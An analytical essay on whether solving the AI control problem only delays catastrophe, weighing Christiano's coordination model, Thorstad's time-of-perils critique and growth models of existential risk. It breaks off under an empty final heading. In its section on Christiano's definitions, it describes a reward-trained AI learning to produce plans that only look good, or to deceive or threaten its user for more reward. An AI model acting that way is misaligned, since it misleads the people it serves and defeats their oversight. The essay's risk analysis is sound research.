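# Destructive technologies, institutional coordination and the value of solving the AI control problem

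## The claim and the terms it rests on

Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) want to keep powerful AI systems from causing a global catastrophe. Even if they succeed, people will go on inventing things, and some later invention may let a single government, group or person destroy civilization. A society that survived AI but couldn't stop its members from using that invention would then be destroyed. On this reasoning, making AI safe only delays the catastrophe, and these researchers might achieve more by building institutions that can keep anyone from obtaining the most destructive technologies.

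In his blog post *Handling destructive technology* (14 November 2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano conceded that solving the AI control problem (roughly, making powerful AI do what its operators want) is just "delaying the inevitable" as far as the need for global coordination goes. But he held that solving it "seems high-impact anyway", broadly because a society that survives AI gets more time, and perhaps better tools, to build the institutions it lacks. Both sides of this dispute can agree that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about how valuable it is to survive AI in a world that still cannot restrain its other inventions.

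In a roundup of his recent posts, Christiano described the essay as an attempt to explain the upside of AI control if humanity must eventually build a "singleton" anyway. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used that word for a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Christiano was granting his critics the premise that a singleton will be needed anyway, which makes his own field look less useful. If no later invention demands coordination on that scale, solving AI control does more than delay a catastrophe, and the case for working on it is stronger than the one he made.

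### What "AI control" meant in 2016

In *Scalable AI control*, another post on the same blog, Christiano defined AI control as getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. He made this more precise by describing a gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values. The gap is wide if engineers know how to build a system that is excellent at increasing some number but don't know how to build one that is equally good at what they care about.

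Christiano's example is a system that learns from rewards. The user presses a button whenever the system completes a task well. This works with a weak system. But once the system is a better party planner than the user, the user can only reward plans that look good, so the system learns to produce those, whether or not the parties would be good. A still more capable system might find that deceiving or threatening the user brings in more reward than planning parties does. This method fails as the system improves, and Christiano wanted methods that keep working and add little overhead. He thought a technique would be great if it made future systems only one percent harder to deploy.

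The low price matters because a solution to the control problem protects the world only if developers use it. One developer who skips it can still build a dangerous system, and is more likely to skip it if it is expensive. The definition also doesn't restrict what operators want, so an AI system that faithfully does what its operator wants will help a would-be mass murderer commit mass murder. Even with a complete solution, institutions would still have to get everyone to adopt it and deal with people who misuse AI that works as intended.

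Christiano was fairly optimistic about the technical problem. In the same post he guessed that doing nothing special about control would be enough, since engineers would probably learn to make AI do what they want by the time they could make it do anything impressive. He compared himself to a car company's safety engineer, who imagines crashes in order to design against them, without predicting that the next model will crash. Calling control work "high-impact" therefore means that it is valuable as insurance, and that value depends on the chance that the problem proves real and nobody would otherwise solve it in time.

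The vocabulary was already unsettled in 2016. Five days after the post on destructive technology, Christiano published *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016). He had taken "control" from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in 2017 he switched to "alignment", which is now the usual word for the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Today "AI control" often has a narrower meaning. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the UK government, lists control separately from alignment and uses the term to mean overseeing AI systems even if they are somewhat misaligned. The older sense covered both, since locking an untrustworthy AI in a secure computer also counted as control. Christiano used the older sense in his 2016 argument, but a present-day reader can substitute "alignment" with little loss of meaning.

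### Destructive technologies and the institutions that could stop them

For this argument, a destructive technology is one that leads to catastrophe unless something keeps nearly everyone from building or misusing it. Many dangerous inventions do not meet this definition. Bostrom's example was chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, for which he thought an imperfectly enforced rule might be enough. The damage grows with the total amount released, so a few violators do not undo everyone else's compliance. He contrasted this with a bacterium-sized robot that copies itself in the natural environment and consumes the biosphere, where "even a single breach could be terminal". He expected such robots to be easier to build than any defence against them. They would also be harder to police than nuclear weapons, since their makers would need neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories.

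Those robots remain hypothetical, but the contrast does not depend on them. It depends on how many people must misbehave before everyone suffers, and how easily they can do it unnoticed. *Surveil things, not people* (Christiano, 2018) describes the extreme case, in which technology is so advanced that one person, freely using their share of humanity's resources, could easily destroy the world. Nuclear weapons would clearly fit the definition if every city council had an arsenal, but they fit it awkwardly now. Several states have had them for decades without ending civilization, so possession by a few governments is evidently survivable for a while, though an all-out war between the states with the largest arsenals might not be.

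Powerful AI belongs in the class as long as the control problem is unsolved and one careless builder is enough to cause the catastrophe. It is an unusual member because solving the control problem could take it out of the class, or most of the way out. Nobody can design an atomic bomb that is harmless no matter who owns it, but an AI system that does what its operator wants is dangerous mainly when the operator is dangerous, and most operators don't want to cause a catastrophe.

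Adequate coordination means institutions able to stop any actor from building or using a catastrophic technology. Christiano called reaching it "getting our house in order". An agency would meet this standard for one kind of technology if it could find a laboratory working on a forbidden pathogen in any country and shut it down over the host government's objections. Bostrom doubted that the world would gain much safety if most countries passed and enforced laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology while a few less scrupulous ones pressed ahead. He thought that paying the holdouts to join might also fail because of strategic bargaining, even if every country would be better off under a treaty that all of them signed.

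By this measure, the restraint of nuclear weapons falls short, because governments have kept most states from acquiring them but have failed with others, such as North Korea. This standard is relevant for a technology that a single user could use to end civilization, though it is harsh on a policy that may have prevented wars. The definition leaves the form of the institutions open. A singleton is one candidate, but a treaty between independent states might work equally well if it were also enforced against states that had refused to sign.

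The timing of adequate coordination matters as much as whether it happens. Pre-emption means that humanity achieves it early enough that nobody ever builds dangerous AI. Similarly, a world authority with real power over every physics laboratory in 1935 could have kept anyone from making an atomic bomb, while one founded in 1946 could at best have collected the existing bombs and prevented new ones. Bostrom instead used the word "preemptive" for a military strike by one state or a coalition against a country that insists on developing this sort of technology without adequate regulation. He wanted democracies to keep that option as a last resort. Pre-emption by institutions might also involve force, but its defining feature is that the institutions are in place before the dangerous AI is.

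A later hurdle is the next danger after AI that humanity can survive only with adequate coordination. An engineered virus is the easiest example to imagine. Bostrom worried about an organism that combines a long latency with high virulence and mortality, so that it would spread widely before anyone fell ill. He pointed to Australian researchers who altered the mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. The resulting strain killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones, and the researchers published the work in the open scientific literature. Mousepox does not affect humans, but Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The researchers meant no harm, so a rule aimed only at people with bad intentions would not have applied to them.

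In the definition, "later" means after powerful AI arrives. Christiano's puzzle concerns a virus of this kind, or something nobody has yet thought of, that appears after that point. If the virus appeared before powerful AI, humanity would already need adequate coordination, and AI control work could not help.

All of this is meant to avoid existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to Bostrom's paper, which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which might kill tens of millions, because humanity as a whole could recover from it. He included a stable and repressive world government that realized only a small part of what humanity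 could have achieved, even if it killed nobody. This second example complicates any plan for adequate coordination, because an institution strong enough to stop every dangerous project on Earth could itself become the catastrophe in the wrong hands. It is also unclear whether the first half of the definition covers a machine that wiped out humanity, since the machine would itself be intelligent life from Earth. The second half covers most such cases, provided the machine then did nothing of much value with the world.

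### Atomic energy and the first version of the worry

The idea that only politics can protect people from some inventions is slightly older than the first use of the atomic bomb. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists under the physicist James Franck sent a memorandum to the US Secretary of War, the *Franck Report* (1945). They wrote that science had often supplied a defence against the weapons it made possible, but could not promise one against nuclear power. That protection "can come only from the political organization of the world". They rejected three alternatives. Secrecy would fail because physicists elsewhere already knew the basic facts, and cornering the supply of uranium would fail because the Soviet Union was too large to have none of its own. Building more bombs than anyone else would not protect a country either, because a surprise attack gave the attacker such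 an advantage. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

Under the agreement Franck and his colleagues described, an international board could post resident agents at the mines and ration uranium ore, or it could allow unlimited production and keep account of every pound. They also passed on a suggestion for compulsory "denaturation", which meant diluting purified isotopes so that they would run a power plant but not a bomb. Denaturation is the memorandum's closest parallel to AI control, because it is a technical change that removes the danger and keeps most of the benefit. Making it compulsory would still require an agreement, and the scientists insisted that an agreement without real controls would not be enough.

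On 15 November 1945, a few months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman read reporters a declaration he had signed with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. According to the Truman Library's transcript (1945), they acknowledged that there could be no adequate military defence against the new weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. They also warned of other weapons still to come that "may constitute as great a threat to civilization", which is the later hurdle. Their conclusion was more sweeping than Christiano's. They said that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee safety from a nation bent on aggression, so the only complete protection was to prevent war.

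The three leaders asked for a United Nations commission. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946) created it on 24 January, by 47 votes to none. The commission's remit covered other weapons of mass destruction as well as the atomic bomb, so governments had at least noticed that an arrangement for one weapon would not be enough. The vote shows that they agreed on the problem, but it is weak evidence that they could agree on a remedy. The American proposal that followed in June, the Baruch Plan, failed.

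Bostrom's 2002 paper extended the worry to technologies that did not yet exist. He recommended moving gradually from national security through unilateral strength towards an integrated international system that could prevent arms races. He doubted that bans would hold, because he thought a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible to stop, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He called the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection comes first, differential technological development.

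Bostrom gave superintelligence a special place in that ordering because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and he argued that having it early would help with the other risks. It could give advice on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanotechnology and a working defence. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument is close to the second half of Christiano's answer, but it depends on somebody solving the control problem first, a large condition that Bostrom did not emphasize here. He also listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the likeliest causes of extinction, and imagined one that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculator, kills the person who asked, and so would be no help against nanotechnology.

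## The argument that solving AI control only delays catastrophe

Bostrom hoped that a friendly superintelligence would help people survive later inventions. The delay argument begins with the same inventions and reaches a much gloomier conclusion about work on AI control:

1. If humanity achieves adequate coordination before anyone can build dangerous AI, nobody will build it, so solving the control problem in advance makes no difference.
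2. If humanity never achieves adequate coordination, some later technology will destroy it, so solving the control problem makes no lasting difference.
3. Therefore, solving the control problem matters only if humanity achieves adequate coordination after dangerous AI becomes possible and before the later hurdle.

Christiano stated the second premise when he wrote that if humanity never gets its house in order, "we are doomed anyway". A reader quoted the passage back to him in the comments on his roundup, *Recent AI control posts*.

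Suppose dangerous AI becomes possible in 2030, and in 2060 any biology student becomes able to make a virus that would kill everyone. If governments set up an effective world authority in 2029, it stops both. If they would not manage it until 2070, everyone dies first, whether or not engineers solve the control problem. But if they manage it in 2045, people survive until then only because the control problem was solved. The delay argument is valid because these three cases cover every possible date, but it is still unclear whether its premises are true and how likely the 2045 case is.

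The premise that an uncoordinated world is doomed is too strong. A society might survive a dangerous invention by luck, or because somebody develops a vaccine in time. Delay alone is also worth a lot to the people who live through it. In the example, solving the control problem gives everyone alive in 2030 up to thirty more years, which most people would consider an excellent result for a research field. The argument is persuasive mainly to people who measure success by how much of humanity's long-run potential survives. Christiano did so, expressing it as a "fraction of the universe".

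### Would a well-ordered society still need AI control?

The reader who quoted the passage doubted that early coordination would make a solution to the control problem unnecessary, because institutions that reliably stop people from doing harm might fail against a superhuman AI. The reader wrote that a house in order for an ordinary family would not stay that way if Magneto, a comic-book villain who can move metal at will, moved in. Christiano answered that if a society's house is totally in order, nobody gets as far as building a powerful unsafe AI, so the society would be safe even if building a superhuman AI instantly destroyed the world.

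This answer works only because "totally in order" is a demanding standard. Suppose an international agency inspects every large data centre except one that it doesn't know about, and a developer builds a dangerous AI there. Even if the agency were the most effective in history, it would not count as adequate coordination. The Magneto objection therefore suggests that few real institutions would meet the standard, though it doesn't refute the premise. Anyone who takes the objection seriously should lower their estimate of the chance of pre-emption.

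Another comment on *Recent AI control posts* gives reasons to lower that estimate further. The commenter questions the assumption that powerful AI requires a mature industrial process. If anyone with an ordinary programming set-up could create it, the comparison with nuclear weapons would fail, because there would be no equivalent of a uranium mine to guard. The commenter also expects any barrier around future technology to give rival agencies and hackers strong incentives to break through it.

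A more serious difficulty for the premise is that the institutions might need AI themselves. One reader thought coordination on this scale was basically impossible unless AI did "incredibly intrusive work all over the place". Christiano pointed out that people who believe this should agree more readily with his overall conclusion, since their view makes AI extremely useful for coordination. He didn't believe it himself. He could imagine a "singleton-lite", a single agency with exclusive access to all technology invented after 1950, which it protects much as a modern state protects its monopoly on violence. The agency would not need sophisticated AI, because it could keep everyone else away from powerful computers. But he conceded that it wasn't clear people could run even a stable singleton-lite without significant progress on AI control.

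That concession matters more than he suggested. If an inspection agency depends on AI to analyse satellite images and shipping records, it needs the AI to report what it finds, and getting it to do so is a control problem. Progress on control would then be one of the causes of early coordination, so it would have made a difference even in the worlds where coordination came first. The effect may be modest, because the AI that such an agency needs is probably much weaker than the AI it exists to prevent, and so should be easier to control.

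The premise is also only that nobody needs to have solved the problem *in advance*. A society that had stopped dangerous AI would probably still want the benefits of safe AI. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* defends the view that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would restrain AI development quite a lot, even if that delayed the benefits of safe superintelligence. Somebody would eventually have to solve the control problem to get those benefits, but they would have decades to do it and could work as slowly as they liked. In those worlds, research done today saves some time but does not determine whether humanity survives.

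### Christiano's model

Christiano put the argument into numbers during an online discussion with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who was more pessimistic than he was about the prospects for aligning AI. He called the model "very crude". It needs only two probabilities:

- P1 is the probability that humanity achieves adequate coordination before it develops AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to the control problem.
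- P2 is the probability that it achieves adequate coordination before the later hurdle, provided that AI doesn't destroy it first.

P2 can't be lower than P1, because a society that coordinates before AI has also coordinated before whatever follows AI.

If no other danger followed AI, solving the control problem would guarantee humanity's survival. Without a solution, humanity would survive only by coordinating before AI, which has probability P1. The solution would therefore add 1 − P1 to the chance of survival. If another danger does follow, the chance of survival without a solution is still P1, since institutions that can stop dangerous AI can also stop the next danger. With a solution, the chance is P2, so the solution adds only P2 − P1.

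To compare the two values, let q be the probability that humanity achieves adequate coordination between AI and the later hurdle, given that it failed to do so before AI. There are two ways to be ready for the later hurdle: coordinate before AI, or fail to do that and catch up afterwards. So

P2 = P1 + (1 − P1) × q

and, after subtracting P1 from both sides,

P2 − P1 = (1 − P1) × q.

The later hurdle multiplies the value of solving the control problem by q, whatever P1 is. Christiano put q at one half or more, so later hurdles reduce the value of control work by at most a factor of two. He thought his disagreement with Dai would realistically account for much less than that. Both already expected destructive technologies, so adding another kind of hurdle would only change when humanity faced the next one.

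If P1 is 0.1 and P2 is 0.55, solving the control problem is worth 0.45. It would be worth 0.9 if nothing dangerous came after AI, so the later dangers halve its value, which is Christiano's factor of two. A one-in-two chance of making a doomed world safe is still an enormous benefit, so a person who accepts these numbers can grant that control only "delays the inevitable" and keep working on it.

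If P2 is only 0.2, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Here q is about 0.11, and the later hurdle removes almost 90% of the value.

The pessimistic case is roughly what happens if AI does nothing to improve politics. Suppose the period between AI and the later hurdle is as long as the period between now and AI, and humanity has a 10% chance of achieving adequate coordination in each. Then P2 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. To get to 0.55, humanity's chance in the second period has to be five times its chance in the first. This could happen if the second period is much longer, if AI makes treaties easier to negotiate and enforce, or if a near miss frightens governments into acting. But q is the chance that a society succeeds after already failing once, and that failure is some evidence that its institutions are worse than people had hoped.

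This creates a tension for anyone who works on control because they have given up on politics. A low P1 makes control look valuable, because coordination is unlikely to make it unnecessary. But their reasons for pessimism about coordination before AI usually apply afterwards as well. If humanity has the same chance p of coordinating adequately in both periods, a solution to the control problem is worth p × (1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to just under 0.01 when p is 0.01. So anyone who thinks that adequate coordination is nearly hopeless, and that AI won't change this, should also think that solving the control problem does very little for humanity's long-run prospects.

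The model also treats AI as certainly catastrophic if nobody solves the control problem, and credits the whole gain to the solution. Extra research is worth less than 0.45 or 0.1, because those figures have to be multiplied by the chance that the research is what gets the problem solved. That lowers the value by the same proportion with or without a later hurdle, so the ratio is still q.

### More than one later hurdle

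The model has one later hurdle, which is certain to be fatal unless humanity has achieved adequate coordination. The future might instead contain many dangers, each survivable with some luck. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano put the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10–20% of the value of the future, and said that humanity can survive only a few losses of that size. Four losses of 20% would leave about 41% of the value, while it would take seven losses of 10% to bring it below half.

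His model extends easily to this kind of future. The extension here is an illustration and not part of his argument, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that humanity has survived AI without adequate coordination and now faces a long series of hurdles. Before each one, it has a probability q of achieving adequate coordination, in which case it is safe for good. If it fails, the hurdle is fatal with probability d. If it fails but gets lucky, it moves on to the next hurdle, where its prospects are exactly the same as before. Call its overall chance of lasting safety L. Then

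L = q + (1 − q) × (1 − d) × L

which rearranges to

L = q / (q + d − qd).

If every hurdle is certain to be fatal (d = 1), L equals q, as in Christiano's model. With q = 0.2 and d = 0.3, L is about 0.45.

| Chance of coordinating before each hurdle (q) | L if d = 0.1 | L if d = 0.3 | L if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.5 |

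So a person can reject Christiano's estimate of one half and still come close to his conclusion. If P1 is 0.1, q is 0.2 and d is 0.3, solving the control problem is worth 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, slightly below the 0.45 in his more optimistic case. The value is this high partly because humanity's institutions get another chance after each hurdle it survives.

This result depends on q staying the same. If inventions arrive faster and faster, institutions have less time before each one. If q starts at 0.2 and halves every time while d stays at 0.3, L drops to about 0.28. The "doomed anyway" premise is true if humanity can never coordinate and the hurdles keep coming, because it will eventually fail to survive one. With only three hurdles, an uncoordinated humanity would survive about a third of the time.

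### Wei Dai's objections

The discussion that produced the model began with a different kind of danger. Dai expected AI systems to face urgent philosophical problems, such as how to improve themselves without losing their values, or how to merge with other AI systems on fair terms. He doubted that researchers could foresee and solve them all in advance. An AI that faithfully served its users might still get one wrong and permanently throw away much of what they cared about.

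Merging is a good example of what he had in mind. Christiano suggested a simple procedure for two equally influential AIs, A and B. They build one powerful agent to secure resources for both, and later flip a coin to decide which of them gets to use the resources. Dai objected that this could be a terrible deal for B. Suppose A values resources in proportion to their amount, while B's valuation is logarithmic, so that each doubling is worth the same to B. A is then indifferent between half of the resources and a coin flip for all of them, but B prefers the guaranteed half. Even if the loser kept 1% of the resources, B would value the gamble only about as much as a guaranteed 10% of them.

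Christiano thought B might face something like a coin flip anyway. Without a deal, A could keep making risky bets until it had either lost everything or become strong enough to win a war. Dai then described a case in which three AIs each hold a third of the universe. A and B can destroy C if they join forces, but no AI can win alone. B can keep its third by doing nothing, so it has something to lose by agreeing to the coin flip. Christiano said that examples like this only slightly raised the losses he expected from bad bargaining.

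His main answer, which applied whether or not these problems were serious, compared philosophical errors to destructive technologies. A society that could stop anyone from releasing a virus could also stop anyone from acting on a philosophical theory before people had thought it through. On this view, a philosophical problem is another later hurdle, and it lowers the value of solving the control problem by no more than the model allows.

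Dai saw a crucial difference between destructive technologies and philosophical hurdles. Nearly every AI, aligned or not, has a reason to prevent a technology that would destroy everything, unless it wants destruction for its own sake. The AIs share that goal and only need to work out how to achieve it. But philosophical hurdles delay only the aligned AIs, which have to wait for humans to decide what they want. Unaligned AIs would gain an advantage from that delay, so they would have no reason to join a global pact to wait, and would keep merging and improving themselves as fast as they could.

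Another participant in the discussion replied that unaligned AIs might not have such simple goals. An AI might need a long and difficult calculation to work out what its own values imply, which would put it in much the same position as an AI waiting for humans to make up their minds. That is probably true of some unaligned AIs, but it does little to answer Dai, since his objection holds if even a few powerful ones have simple goals.

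His objection depends on powerful unaligned AIs existing alongside the aligned ones, and there would be few of them if the solution to the control problem required as few extra resources as Christiano hoped. Even if there are many, Christiano's equation still holds, and the objection is a reason for a lower q, because some of the most capable parties would be working against the institutions that humanity needs.

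Dai also objected directly to the estimate of q. One half seemed "really high" to him, and he couldn't see how Christiano had arrived at it. He took Christiano to be arguing in the essay only that AI could help coordination as much as it helped people create destructive technologies.

He was right that the one doesn't follow from the other. Suppose that without AI, adequate coordination would take 400 years on average and the later hurdle would take 100 years on average to arrive, and that each has a constant chance of happening in any given year. Coordination then comes first with probability

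(1/400) / (1/400 + 1/100) = 0.2.

If AI speeds up both coordination and destruction tenfold, their average times fall to 40 and 10 years, and q is still 0.2, as it would be for any equal speedup. To raise q to one half in this example, AI would have to speed up coordination four times as much as destruction. Christiano's estimate therefore needs a further assumption, either that humanity's chances are already about even or that AI helps coordination more than destruction.

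### What the model takes for granted

In Christiano's model, adequate coordination lasts forever once humanity achieves it. Real institutions collapse, and allowing for this makes the discount larger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the institutions collapse at some point, and that the next danger they were holding back then kills everyone. In the optimistic case, where P1 is 0.1 and P2 is 0.55, solving the control problem raises the chance of survival from 0.05 to 1 if there is no later hurdle, since humanity no longer needs the institutions. If there is a later hurdle, the chance rises to only 0.275. The solution is therefore worth 0.95 without a later hurdle and 0.225 with one, so the discount grows from a factor of two to a factor of about four.

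P2 is also fixed in the model, although it probably depends on how the control problem is solved. A government that solved it first might use its lead to impose a worldwide ban on dangerous research, which would raise P2 but might be frightening for other reasons. If everyone instead got cheap, obedient AI at the same time, humanity might face the later hurdle sooner. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argued that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the raw power it will confer and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, rather than a rogue system escaping control. If he is right, the kind of world a solution produces could matter as much as whether anyone finds one. P1 might also change, because governments have less reason to stop anyone from building AI if they believe the control problem is solved.

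Another simplification is that uncontrolled AI leads to catastrophe immediately. On AXRP, Christiano described a slower process, in which people delegate more and more work to AI systems that aren't doing what they want. They find it hard to stop, partly because nothing else does the work as efficiently and partly because they may not be sure anything is going wrong. He said that opting out "might be a very hard coordination problem". Institutions that arrive after the dangerous AI could then still prevent catastrophe, so solving the control problem would be worth somewhat less than the model implies, and building institutions would be worth more.

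Finally, the model gives every surviving world a value of 1, whether it is a free society or a permanent dictatorship. If humanity achieves coordination after AI mainly because AI makes mass surveillance easy, the worlds saved by solving the control problem could be worse than average. Valuing those worlds half as much as a free society would cut the 0.45 in the optimistic case to 0.225. Treating all surviving worlds as equally good can also understate the value of control. A society that coordinated early and never built powerful AI would survive, but it might miss most of what it could have achieved with AI it could control.

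## How later dangers limit the value of surviving AI

Christiano models one later hurdle and considers whether humanity will be ready for it. Other writers on existential risk use a probability of catastrophe per century, which makes the delay argument more general. Removing one danger is worth little if the risk from all other dangers stays high forever.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) directed this argument at people who think that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. He argued that the more dangerous they think the world is, the less they should expect to gain by removing part of the danger.

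### If the world stays dangerous

Thorstad began with a Simple Model that he took from the philosopher Toby Ord and from Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of catastrophe in each century is also constant, at r, and every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

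If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, where v is the value of one century of human life, compared with 999v if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Suppose this century's risk is cut by a fraction f and the risk in later centuries stays at r. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century and expects v(1 − r)/r from the later ones, for a total of v/r. The cut raises the chance of survival by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth the same whether the risk per century is 20% or 2%, because at the higher level the cut removes more risk but the expected future is proportionally shorter.

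If the risk of extinction this century is 20% and half of it comes from AI, eliminating the AI risk removes a 10% chance of extinction. On average, this gains humanity half a century, which is worth 0.5v.

That figure somewhat understates the value of AI control because it assumes that the risk returns to 20% next century, whereas a solution to the control problem would presumably keep working. If it permanently removed AI's ten percentage points of risk and no other risk replaced them, the future would be worth 9v instead of 4v, a gain of 5v. Some protections are temporary, however. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extended the model to risk reductions lasting any number of years, and gave the example of a law restricting computing power for AI that is overturned after an election five years later.

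The result also depends on every century being equally valuable. Thorstad also considered cases where the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, or to the square of that number. Removing the AI half of this century's risk is then worth 2.5v with linear growth and 22.5v with quadratic growth. Growth makes survival more valuable, but it raises the value of reducing risk much more for optimists, since they expect humanity to be around for the best centuries. With linear growth, halving a risk of 0.2% is worth 250v.

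### If the danger ends

Thorstad thought that the best way for pessimists to rescue their position was the time-of-perils hypothesis, which he traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

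fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it is always less than v. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period.

In the same example, if the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, N is 1 and removing the AI half is worth 0.1v + 99.9v = 100v. That is 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%, although the AI researchers have done the same work.

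The benefit shrinks quickly if the dangerous period is long or the safe period is not very safe:

| Length of the dangerous period | Value if risk then falls to 0.1% | Value if risk then falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 100v | 10v |
| 2 centuries | 80v | 8.1v |
| 10 centuries | 13.9v | 1.8v |
| 20 centuries | 1.9v | 0.6v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v |

In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad compared this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and can expect a long, happy life afterwards. It makes sense for them to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

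When Christiano wrote about humanity getting its house in order, he was describing a one-way move from high risk to low risk. His q, the chance of coordinating after AI but before the later hurdle, therefore does the work of the time-of-perils hypothesis. To put it into the example, suppose that if humanity survives this century it has a probability q of moving to the 0.1% level, and otherwise stays at 20% for ever. Removing the AI half is worth

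0.1 × [v + q × 999v + (1 − q) × 4v].

This is 0.5v if q is zero and 100v if q is one. If q is one half, it is about 50v, half the maximum, which is Christiano's factor of two again. So he and Thorstad agree on the mathematics. Thorstad's pessimistic results come from worlds where q is close to zero, and the two disagree about whether q is that low in our world.

The one-shot version is also harsher than necessary. If humanity has a 10% chance of coordinating at the start of every later century, the dangerous period lasts ten centuries on average, and removing the AI half is worth 36v, compared with only 13.9v if the period were certain to last ten centuries. Most of the value comes from the chance that the danger ends early, so a defender of the hypothesis doesn't have to believe that an early end is probable.

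### Will the danger end?

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall, mainly because pessimists blame new technology for today's risk and much more new technology is coming. Without some further argument, their own reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He considered three arguments that it will fall: that humanity will grow wiser, that it will grow richer and spend more on safety, and that it will settle other planets.

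Settling other planets would help protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord put the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Thorstad found it hard to imagine a few colonists on Mars defeating a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth. I think few people who work on AI would disagree.

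Thorstad's reply on wisdom is weaker. He considered unity as one form of wisdom, and argued that for a country with 5% of the world's population, merging everyone into a single actor would multiply the number of people it looks after by twenty. That would give it at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk, but the drop in risk from 20% to 0.1% is a factor of 200. This argument treats unity only as a reason to care more. Adequate coordination also requires the ability to stop other people, and a country that cares enormously about engineered viruses still can't close a laboratory in another country. Thorstad is more convincing when he complains that Sagan and Ord gave few details about how humanity would become wise enough.

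The argument from wealth is the most developed of the three. It borrows from the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than extra income. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a growth model in 2020 in which existential risk follows the same path. Thorstad objected that consumption drives the risk in that model, while pessimists mostly worry about technology. He also pointed out that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it.

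Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model with technology as a direct source of risk. A planner decides what fraction x of the consumption that technology makes possible people should actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. If A is the level of technology, the risk at any moment is

δ × Aᵅ × xᵝ,

where δ, α and β are positive constants. Better technology always raises the risk if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society that stops increasing its consumption and puts all further growth into safety can bring the risk down.

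Whether a society wants to give up consumption for safety depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and if it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. They proved that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely under a planner's best policy only if γ is above 1. Wellbeing then has an upper limit, so a rich society gains little from consuming more but would still lose everything if it died out, which they summarize as "Safety is a luxury." Economists' estimates of γ are often above 1, and the result holds even if the planner cares much less about the distant future than about the present.

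In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and the risk is now about 0.1% a year. It starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of never destroying itself. The 65% figure is not a forecast, because they chose some of the inputs to make the rise and fall in risk easy to see.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner thought that the new model held up against Thorstad's criticism. It addresses his point about technology and, to some extent, his doubt that impatient voters would pay for safety, but not his objection that real societies are not run by an optimal planner. Safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer the others to pay for it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the earlier model, a commenter similarly objected that fear of being conquered can motivate spending on dangerous technology however rich everyone is.

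This objection is decisive for the present question because a single planner who sets policy for the whole world is already very close to adequate coordination. The model gives good reason to think that a coordinated humanity would choose to be safe, even if it were fairly selfish, but much less reason to think that humanity will become coordinated, which is what q measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accepted that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion that faster growth reduces risk.

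Stopping all invention would not necessarily protect a society from later dangers. If a society stopped inventing and its risk of destruction stayed at 0.1% a year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. A new version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero. Stagnation is safer, however, if the danger comes from making new discoveries rather than from living with old ones.

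### The route that runs through AI

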